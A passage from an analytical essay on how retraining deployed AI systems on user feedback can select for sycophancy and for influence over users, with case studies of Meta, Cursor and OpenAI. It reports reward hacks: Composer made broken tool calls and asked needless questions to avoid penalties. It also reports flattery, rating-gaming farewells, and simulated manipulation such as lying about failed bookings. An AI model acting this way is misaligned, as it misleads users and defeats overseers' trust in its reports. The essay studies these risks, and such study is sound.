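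In the earlier illustration, this design would separate B's quality from its influence. In week twelve, the fixed group would give B 74.5 per cent approval and the fresh group 69 per cent. The 5.5-point gap is B's influence, and the fresh group's rating shows that B is still a point worse than A for people it hasn't changed.

Google used this design to study ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this happened because people learned to ignore advertisements after seeing or clicking poor ones, and to pay attention after good ones.

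Each study took about three months, so the researchers also built models that predict the long-term effect from short-term measures. The findings led Google to change its auction's ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to people's satisfaction after a click. They also led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, whereas short tests might have supported showing more ads.

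Google was deliberately selecting for influence on its users' future behaviour. This served the users, because fewer and better advertisements made them more willing to click. But the method measures only how behaviour changes, so a company that used it to maximise ratings would select for flattery or dependence if either made people rate more generously later.

### Versions that learn from each other's users

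A test can also misattribute effects when both versions keep learning from a common pool of data, because each version learns from people whom the other has changed. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias* and reports evidence of it from a test on a recommender with millions of users. In that test, some countries received an algorithm that boosted recent content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose viewing overlapped more with the treated countries also engaged more with the boosted content.

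One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, but each version then has less data to learn from. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the data instead, so that each version learns less from examples it probably would not have produced.

Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm and suppress the loops between algorithms. This makes sense if the aim is to predict what happens after launch, but the more accurate test also gives a version more credit for having changed its users.

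The same conflict appears in a check proposed by Li, Wang and Wang (2025) in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. They prove that pooled data can make the worse of two algorithms look better. An algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far learns too little on its own, but in a shared test it can learn from the other algorithm's experiments without the losses from running its own. To detect such errors, they suggest giving more users the apparent winner and checking whether overall performance falls.

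In the illustration with weekly reassignment, A always leads B by one point. Yet average approval in week twelve is 72.25 per cent if half the users get B each week, and only 71.125 per cent if a quarter do. By this check, the test result favours the wrong version. To a company that cares only about approval, a test that gives no credit for influence looks faulty.

### How strong the selection can be

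A choice between two candidates carries very little information about a model with billions of weights, and major releases are infrequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, whereas population-based training selects many times within a single run.

A rough calculation shows how much a few releases could raise influence. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Suppose that influence accounts for a tenth of the variance in scores, that later versions inherit it fully, and that the candidates vary as much each time. Choosing the best of two then raises influence by 0.18 of its standard deviation per release, or about 0.9 over five releases. Choosing the best of ten raises it by about 2.4 over five releases. Noisy tests and incomplete inheritance would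 reduce these figures, and selecting among many small changes between releases would increase them.

Developers can also select against influence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that they inspect candidates with tests that play no part in training, so the release decision often works against behaviour that training rewarded. The essay adds that a model whose goal is to be deployed would be less likely to fail these tests. For models without that goal, the main limitation is whether developers have a test for the influence. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process.

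## Deployed systems that retrain on their users' reactions

In 2024, Williams and colleagues could cite only a few platforms publicly known to train chatbots on user feedback, among them the companion apps Chai and Replika. Since then, Meta, OpenAI and the makers of the programming tool Cursor have each described a cycle of retraining on user feedback in some detail. These accounts can be used to check real systems against the four conditions for selecting for influence: variation between versions, inheritance, a comparison late enough to include changes in users, and attribution of the benefit to the version that caused it.

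All three companies report that users reacted better to some of the newer versions, but better engagement alone doesn't show that the users changed. People whose tastes haven't changed will still use a version more if it answers faster or can draw pictures.

### Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* covers fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven of them before the public launch in July 2024, then released eight more at intervals of 19 to 41 days. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

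1. Meta logs millions of chats with the current version, filters out private and unsafe material, and draws a varied sample in which no single character accounts for more than 3 per cent.
2. Trained annotators read these chats, or talk to the characters themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies.
3. Meta trains a preference model to predict the annotators' choices. It also trains smaller models to predict what users do, such as sending another message within ten minutes or giving a thumbs up.
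4. Candidate models write several replies to each logged prompt. Meta keeps the highest-scoring replies and uses them, with other data, to fine-tune its general-purpose model Llama 3.1 70B.
5. Reinforcement learning then raises the preference model's score for one reply at a time, while the earlier part of each conversation stays as it was in the logs.
6. Meta runs offline checks on the candidates and a seven-day A/B test, typically with a tenth of the traffic on each side.

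Step 5 is a strict form of myopic training. A reply gets no credit for what the user does next, because no user responds to it.

The A/B test has two main measures. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. *Depth* is the amount of engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. The table gives the percentage change in each measure for each public release relative to the version in service. An asterisk marks changes whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns give the *win rate*, which is how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

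| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 | +3.5 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| V9 | +1.7* | +1.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10 | +2.1* | +3.8* | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11 | +4.5* | +18.2* | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| V12 | +0.05 | −2.9* | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| V13 | +2.1* | +19.4* | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| V14 | +8.8* | +11.2* | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15 | +0.4 | +5.0* | 55.7 | 50.3 |

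Six of the eight versions in *CharacterFlywheel* beat the baseline on both breadth and depth, four of them by more than the margin of error on both. V8 lost breadth and V12 lost depth, so the paper's summary that seven of eight versions beat the baseline is true of each measure separately.

Some of the gain came from adding pictures. V9 could send them on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent over a text-only version, about as much as V9 gained in total. V10 could also send them without being asked, which Meta considers the main reason for that version's improvement.

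The cycle also depends on fresh data. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from chats with the latest version and the other on prompts from chats with older versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. Chats with different versions therefore differ in ways that matter for training. But these chats include the versions' own replies, so they would differ even if the users had stayed the same.

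### A release that overfitted

V12 came out in November 2024. The preference model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's on users' chats 70.7 per cent of the time, the highest figure of any release, but engagement did not improve. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to overfitting in training, which pushed V12 towards kinds of replies that the preference model scored unreliably. V12's win rate on internal chats was only 43.7 per cent.

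Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It also aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent and regards anything above 65 per cent as risky. According to the paper, the later releases kept to these limits, but in its own results V14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent on users' chats. V14 still had the largest gain in breadth, and V11 also did well despite exceeding the limit. The gap looks like the better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12, which failed, compared with 11 for V14 and 3 for V11, but one failed release is very little to calibrate a warning on.

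The preference model also goes out of date quickly. A model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' favourite in 61 per cent of pairs from that month's live chats, but in only 50 to 51 per cent of pairs from the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored the accuracy. The chats and replies being judged were also changing, and the judges were annotators, not users, so the drop does not show that users' tastes were shifting from month to month.

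### How the characters fare on the four conditions

During its A/B test, Meta can attribute changes in users' feedback to the version that caused them, because each group keeps its version for the week. But a week would capture only about 15 per cent of a version's influence if that influence built up as slowly as the effects of ranking changes on social media. The test may even favour the version already in service, because its users have had weeks to get used to it.

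It's also unclear how often the test determined whether Meta deployed a version, since Meta lists even V12 among its deployed models. The test more clearly influenced the choice of training methods. For example, Meta compared two reinforcement learning methods from the same starting point and switched to the one that gave 1.52 per cent more breadth. This kind of choice meets the inheritance condition because later versions keep using the method, even though each one starts again from Llama 3.1.

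A model can also inherit habits from logged chats. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the preference model scored them, so emojis could not earn any reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier replies in the conversation.

Before the launch, Meta's human comparisons limited the credit a version could get for influencing later turns of a conversation. At every turn, an annotator saw one reply from each version and chose the better one, but the conversation continued with a randomly chosen reply, regardless of the annotator's choice. If one version steered the chat towards a pleasant subject, the other benefited just as much. Meta did this to keep the comparison fair, but it is also a small-scale form of context swapping.

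Variation is the hardest condition to judge because nobody has reported how much the candidates differed in their effects on users. The cycle could select for influence that develops within days but would mostly miss influence that takes months.

### Hearts, thumbs and farewells

Meta relies on annotators for the main reward because it found users' own reactions too easy to exploit. Users often give a thumbs up to a character's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict thumbs scores wordy answers above questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when thanks and good wishes are common, so training on these reactions encourages flattery. Some kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play, have unusual ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a model can predict reactions well from the kind of chat alone, without assessing the reply.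 Predictions also depend on the user's mood in earlier turns. Meta therefore uses predicted reactions only to help rank the example replies in step 4.

Another team at the company did use a reaction as a direct reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe training Llama models on the heart emoji that users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave three versions to randomly chosen groups of users:

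| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28 per cent increase raised the share of replies that got a heart from 0.100 to 0.128 per cent. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

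A developer who wanted users to depend on the assistant would be unlikely to choose this result. Han and colleagues suspect that such farewells raise ratings now but reduce engagement later. This is a case of gaming the current rating, and here it probably reduces the assistant's influence on future ratings.

Long-run behaviour did affect the choice of reward, however. The team compared several reactions by how well they predicted whether a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies that got a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs up, and this was one reason the team chose hearts. Online platforms use surrogates in a similar way, giving a short-sighted learner a reward chosen for its link to a later outcome. But the link between hearts and staying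 is only a correlation. People who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and stay longer, in which case training for hearts might not make anyone stay longer.

The same paper contains indirect evidence about how much slow influence mattered. The team scored ten versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions. The correlation was 0.95. A score on fixed prompts cannot include anything a version does to its users over time, so at most about a tenth of the variation in live results could come from effects the scores did not track. Influence could still account for part of the other nine tenths if the versions with the most lovable replies also changed users the most. The ten versions had not been trained for hearts, so the correlation might be weaker for versions that had.

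Han and colleagues propose using the predicted rate of heart reactions, together with other checks, to decide which models to release. That would be safer than deciding by a long A/B test, which gives a model time to influence users' later feedback, but it would still favour flattery.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a far faster cycle. Composer is the model that writes and edits code in Cursor, a tool now called Grok Build on Cursor's website. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all of the model's weights, and runs the new checkpoint through fixed coding tests. It releases the checkpoint if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

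The company retrains quickly so that the model being trained is identical, or nearly identical, to the one that produced the data. Using older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Shorter waits might explain some of the improvement in satisfaction.

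Two reward hacks appeared along the way:

- *Broken tool calls.* Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The company originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The fix was to count broken calls as failures.
- *Needless questions.* Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote could not be penalised. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The company noticed that the editing rate was dropping sharply and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

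Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are a bigger risk with live users than in simulation but are also harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get work done will object, so each hack works as a bug report. That is plausible for the two hacks they describe, which either left tasks undone or changed a metric the company was monitoring. The argument is less reassuring when a model influences how its users react. If programmers came to trust Composer and stopped checking its edits carefully, they would keep more of the edits and complain less, so both measures of satisfaction would improve. Nothing suggests that this happened at Cursor, but the company could not distinguish it from better code using those two measures alone.

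Cursor's cycle meets the inheritance condition more fully than Meta's, since each update adjusts the weights of the checkpoint in service, but it falls short on attribution. A change in programmers' habits that takes a week to develop could span more than thirty checkpoints, and the later ones would get most of the benefit, whether or not they helped cause it. The checkpoints also usually run one after another, and the fixed tests before each release cannot reward influence. Two versions compete directly only in the A/B test, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how long it ran.

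Training can still reinforce influence that is rewarded quickly. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The company expects future models to work on longer tasks and get user input only every few hours, and it is adapting its training cycle to rewards that cover a complete outcome. If one such reward covered several exchanges with the same person, training could credit an early exchange for making that person easier to satisfy later.

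### Return visits as a yardstick at OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest documented case of a company choosing a version of a model because users liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose it, drawing on interviews by *The New York Times* with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, then A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

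By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that a version called HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway, and has confirmed that it did so because of positive signals from trial users.

The inner loop had already caused much of the damage. OpenAI believes that the new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began fully reverting to the earlier version on Monday.

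This case meets more of the conditions than Cursor's. The candidate versions differed, and each group's reactions counted toward the version it had used. Return visits also come later than a thumbs up, so counting them can favor versions whose effects last at least a day. But people who already enjoyed flattery will return to a flattering assistant without having changed, so the return rate isn't evidence that HH influenced its users' tastes.

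Later versions inherited little from HH itself, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. But its replacement, GG, had the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A trait can survive just because it comes in the same model as something the developer wants.

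OpenAI's remedies have conflicting aims. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it added that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness and that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. It explained that people come back to a useful product, and that it did not judge success by time spent.

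Longer measurement should help against flattery that pleases people at first but irritates them by the third week. However, it also meets the timing condition more fully, because users have had longer to change. It still doesn't show whether people return because the assistant helped or because they now find it hard to do without.

A second remedy against selection for influence is OpenAI's commitment to block a launch over concerns about behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. This relies on somebody noticing the behaviour, as the team responsible for tone did with HH.

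OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer and safer model, GPT-5, was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal but did not prevent it. Fortune (2026) reported that protests had saved the model once, but that OpenAI would retire it on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day.

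### Simulated users who stay the same

Experiments by Williams and colleagues show that much of this can happen without any change in users. In each round, they collected simulated conversations with the current model and updated it on the best- and worst-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had been through safety training. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character and behaved well with everyone else.

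Fixed language models played the users and gave the ratings throughout, so nothing the model being trained did in one round could make them rate more generously in the next. Its manipulation had to raise the rating within the same conversation. The current rating alone can also explain Meta AI's farewells and the flattery in GPT-4o.

Williams and colleagues tried giving the model credit over conversations of up to ten steps, but it did not become significantly more harmful than with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, so the result is only weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

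Training on the 2 per cent of exploitable users did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A sycophancy test like those OpenAI has since added to its release process could therefore miss behaviour aimed at a small group. Filtering the training data had mixed results. When another language model removed conversations that it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

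### Retraining without ratings

A developer can end up training on users' reactions without collecting any. People publish or keep the generated texts they find useful and discard the rest, and later models learn from what remains. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that training on the kept texts is equivalent to a special case of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for each text people keep and 0 for each they discard.

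With those rewards, discarded texts don't change the model's weights, and each kept text becomes more likely, just as in ordinary training on that text. If an earlier version of the model wrote the text, the two methods are equivalent only if the text's contribution to the update is multiplied by a ratio, the probability that the current model gives the text divided by the probability that the earlier version gave it.

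Nobody writes this reward down, so nobody can inspect it before training. The paper warns that it could conflict with a model's safety training. If a model changed what people consider worth keeping, it would also change the reward. Later models trained on the surviving texts would learn from the new standard, even if they had no part in changing it.

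## What one model version passes on to the next

When people keep some of a model's texts and a later model trains on them, the later model inherits something from the earlier one without sharing any of its weights. Inheritance is one of the four conditions for selecting influence, and a version can pass traits on in three ways:

- *Weights.* In continual training, each version starts from the previous version's weights, as at Cursor, so it begins with all of that version's habits. In restarted training, each version starts again from a fixed base model, as at Meta, and the old weights contribute nothing.
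- *Text.* Developers train new versions on answers that older versions wrote, or on conversations that older versions took part in.
- *Human choices.* Developers reuse reward signals, training settings and rules for filtering data, and users decide which outputs to keep and share.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a harmless habit passed from one model to the next through text and human choices. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, and later models used it even more. The company found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers that used this personality contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. During training the habit also spread to answers without the personality, and mentions of goblins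 turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding what caused the goblin mentions, so the old reward and the old text could both have carried the habit over, even if users didn't like goblins.

### When copying exaggerates a bias

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied what happens when models learn from data that earlier models labelled. In each round, people label some new examples, the current model labels others, and a new model trains from scratch on all the data collected so far.

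Their main illustration is a set of photographs of healthcare workers that don't reveal who is a nurse and who is a doctor. Two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone in the new photographs a nurse. If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share of "nurse" labels in the data rises to 83 per cent. A model that samples its labels, choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, leaves the share unchanged.

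They also prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and that a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. Let b be the excess bias that eventually builds up in the data. The model's own excess is then at most b + δ. In the long run a share k/(m + k) of the data comes from models, so b can't exceed kδ/m, and the model's excess can't exceed

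δ(m + k)/m.

With four model-labelled examples for every human one, the bias can reach at most five times δ, however many rounds follow.

In their experiments, how far the predictions became skewed depended on how closely the models reproduced their data. An image classifier trained on data in which half the images showed dogs predicted dogs only 0.8 percentage points more often after 90 rounds, with 80 per cent of the new labels coming from models. A model that labelled people in photographs became much more skewed. For activities that the data associated with women, people had labelled 70 per cent of the subjects as female, while the first model labelled 90 per cent as female and the model after 16 rounds labelled 97 per cent. For activities associated with men, the labels shifted towards male.

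The language model GPT-2 showed the same contrast between picking and sampling. The average number of quotation marks in its texts rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled. Chat assistants usually sample their answers, which should make copying fairly stable if, as Taori and Hashimoto assume, all of the model's output goes back into the data. But if developers keep only the highest-scoring answers, as Meta does for its example replies, they exaggerate whatever those answers have in common, even if the model samples.

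Copying can also pull a trait towards what the base model would do anyway. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a result from research on language evolution. If each learner in a chain learns from the previous one's output by Bayes' rule, the chain converges to the learners' prior, which is what they assumed before seeing any data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this to models trained on their own text and treats the model's built-in biases as the prior. On this account, a trait foreign to the base model should fade after repeated restarts, while one the base model already tends towards should grow.

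Filtering the text may not stop a trait from passing on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained one model (the student) on sequences of numbers written by another (the teacher) that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. They reported that this happens only if both models share a base model, as successive versions of an assistant often do. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found the effect between different models, but it was much weaker. Among students that picked up a preference more strongly than any control, the median increase in the probability of naming the favoured animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. The median was between 0.8 and 6.0 points when they were same-sized models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data,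 or both.

Researchers still disagree about how reliable this channel is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all of the model's weights, rather than only a small added set as in the method called LoRA. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect when updating all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

### Seven traits over repeated training

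An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this describes models that train on their predecessors' outputs, or whether a trait gets stronger each time. They used seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about the shares of the chip company NVIDIA, and misalignment in the form of reckless advice. Each run went like this:

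1. They trained an initial model on a small set of examples that showed the trait, which produced the seed model.
2. The seed model answered everyday questions or wrote short documents.
3. They trained the next model on this output, then had that model produce the data for the one after it, and so on.
4. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each version's responses to 12 test prompts from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence.

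A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth onwards.

| Training method | Starting point of each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Training on documents | Initial model | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Training on documents | Previous version | No clear amplification |
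| Preference training | Previous version | Strong amplification for bliss and lucky, moderate for contempt, very slight for misalignment |
| Preference training | Initial model | Almost no amplification |

The few cases of amplification under supervised fine-tuning were fragile. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. More data made copying steadier without making the trait grow. Bliss kept roughly the same strength with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, and with enough data a trait could last for at least 20 cycles.

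Roe and colleagues find this reassuring, because a new version would at worst show a trait about as strongly as the last one. It is less reassuring if developers also choose between versions, because repeated selection can strengthen a trait that each version passes on at full strength, even if copying doesn't.

They also reran the amplifying cases of supervised fine-tuning with new random seeds. With the original seed model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified, 36 of them involving hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model as well, only 1 of 170 did. The second figure is low partly because the trait was hard to implant. For hopelessness, the seed model barely showed the trait after training on 14 examples but showed it at 40 per cent strength with 16. A retrained seed model often didn't show the trait at all, so there was nothing to amplify.

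### Preference training and accumulated steps

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was the method that reliably amplified traits. It trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest version and the rejected ones from the initial model. With continual training, the trait grew from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme. It also grew when the rejected answers came from the version before the latest one.

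Restarting from the initial model mostly prevented this. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large data set in each cycle, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

Continual training alone doesn't explain the amplification, because continual training on documents produced none. Imitation gives a model a fixed target, so the model has nothing more to learn once it writes like its predecessor. A preference pair instead pushes the model towards one kind of answer and away from another, and these changes add up if each version starts from the previous version's weights.

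Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newest version's answers, and had no real or simulated users rate any answers. Real users might stop preferring the newest version's answers as the trait became extreme. The result therefore shows what a consistent preference would do to a model, but not that people have one. They might develop one if their tastes shifted to match the model's answers. The experiments also used small data sets, single questions instead of conversations, and models from only two families.

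Amplified traits usually made the models less coherent. The luckiest fine-tuned model eventually produced almost nothing but emojis. With continual preference training, coherence scores often stayed high, but sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, presumably because a broken model is of little use. The deterrent looks weak for sycophancy, because the fine-tuned models that became more sycophantic remained fluent on the surface while praising plans such as stopping medication.

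### Concentration, oscillation and collapse

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, provide a theory of repeated preference training. They analyse identity preference optimisation, a close relative of DPO that is easier to solve exactly, and reach similar conclusions for DPO. Both methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. Three settings determine what happens over many rounds:

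- α is how closely the reference follows the latest version, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for the latest version itself
- β is the strength of each update
- λ is the share of the compared answers that the latest version wrote.

With only two possible answers, A and B, and a fixed reference that gives them equally often, their update simplifies to

Lₜ₊₁ = αLₜ + β(p − ½),

where L is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives A instead of B, and p is the share of comparisons that A wins. Suppose that users prefer A only 60 per cent of the time and that β = 5, so each round adds 0.5 to L.

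| α | How often the model eventually gives A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 | approaches 100%, passing 99% after ten rounds |

A mild preference can therefore eliminate B almost entirely. This fits the results of Roe and colleagues, who used each cycle's starting model as the reference. Their continual runs correspond to α = 1, where the steps accumulate without limit, and their restarted runs correspond to α = 0, where each cycle takes one step from the same starting point.

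With more than two answers, the source of the comparisons also matters. Say A beats B 60 per cent of the time, and both beat a third answer, C, 95 per cent of the time. Comparisons with C don't help separate A from B. As the model learns to avoid C, more of its self-generated comparisons involve only A and B, and the gap between them widens. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases in which a few good answers compete above a long tail of poor ones. If preferences are consistent in this way and α = 1, the model eventually *collapses*, putting all its probability on the top answer. With α below 1, it can still come arbitrarily close to this if βλ/(1 − α) is large.

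Preferences can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for example because people weigh accuracy, warmth and brevity differently from one comparison to the next. A model that favours A then produces many answers for C to beat, so the next versions move towards C, then towards B, then back to A. If each winner wins with probability ½ + a and the model starts near an even mix, it oscillates forever when

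α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

When α = 1, any share of self-generated comparisons is enough. But for any set of preferences, the process converges to a single stable mix if α and βλ are small enough.

Chen and colleagues checked this on preferences derived from a public data set of human ratings, with four answers to each prompt. They ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on 4,924 consistent cases and 118 cyclic ones. Raising α or βλ made the consistent cases more concentrated and the cyclic ones swing more widely. They did not train a language model in these runs, so the results show how the formula behaves with realistic preferences, but not how fast a real assistant would collapse.

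This theory assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. A company's assistant could therefore become more extreme with every release, and beat its oldest rivals in every comparison, without changing any user's preferences.

### Repeated filtering by the owner and the public

Outputs often pass through two filters before they reach a later model. The company chooses what to train on, and users choose what to keep or share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model this as a repeated game between an owner and a public. At each filter, someone sees several outputs and tends to pick the ones with the highest reward by their own standards. The long-run outcome depends on how far the two sides' favourite outputs overlap:

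- If their favourites are the same, everything else disappears exponentially fast.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the outputs in the overlap survive.
- If their favourites don't overlap at all, the owner's favourites survive, and among these the ones that the public likes best.

They also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can have three attractive properties at once: preserving the favourites unique to each side, giving both sides equal influence, and reaching the same outcome whatever the first model was like.

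The owner's advantage depends on how the public's choices get back into training. In the paper's equations, the next model copies what the owner kept, while the public's picks only join the pool of data. If instead the owner's and the public's choices both reweight the model's outputs in every round, and each choice is made from a large number of outputs, then each round multiplies an output's share by a factor proportional to e raised to the sum of its owner and public rewards. The output with the highest sum eventually dominates, regardless of who chooses first, and it may be neither side's favorite.

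A small test with GPT-2, in which the two sides preferred different lengths of text, gives only weak support for the owner's advantage. When their preferred ranges didn't overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it's unclear whether the result matched the owner's preference.

The two versions of the model treat a trait such as flattery differently. If the owner's filter comes first and consistently rejects flattery, the trait can't survive, however much users like it. If the rewards are added together, a strong enough liking among users can outweigh a mild objection from the owner. Both versions assume that tastes are fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let tastes change in response to the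 model, and find that an early advantage can lock in.

### The inheritance that influence would need

In the earlier calculation, choosing the better of two candidates raised influence by 0.18 standard deviations per release if later versions inherited the gain fully. If each version inherits only a share h of the gain accumulated so far, the total gain levels off at 0.18/(1 − h), which is 0.36 standard deviations for h = 0.5 and 1.8 for h = 0.9. Selection therefore builds up influence over many releases only if inheritance is nearly complete.

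Continual preference training comes closest to providing inheritance between model versions, because each version starts with its predecessor's habits. If answers that influence future feedback win even slightly more than half of their comparisons, each round of training can strengthen the habit of giving them.

After a restart, a model's influence can survive only in text or in the developer's choices. Text passes on a trait most easily when the trait shows in single replies, as a flattering tone does. A tendency that works over weeks, such as gradually making a person less inclined to check answers, may be spread thinly over many conversations. A new version trained on separate replies could copy their wording but lose the pattern that connected them. Copying also tends to preserve what the base model would readily do and gradually weaken other tendencies.

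A reused reward or training setting can produce the influence afresh in each new version, whether or not any single reply shows it.

The next version also has the same users, including any who have become easier to please. Keeping these users passes on the result of the influence but not the tendency to exert it. A successor without that tendency would receive the higher ratings only while the change in its users lasted, because it would do nothing to renew that change.

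## Users whose preferences and behaviour change with the model

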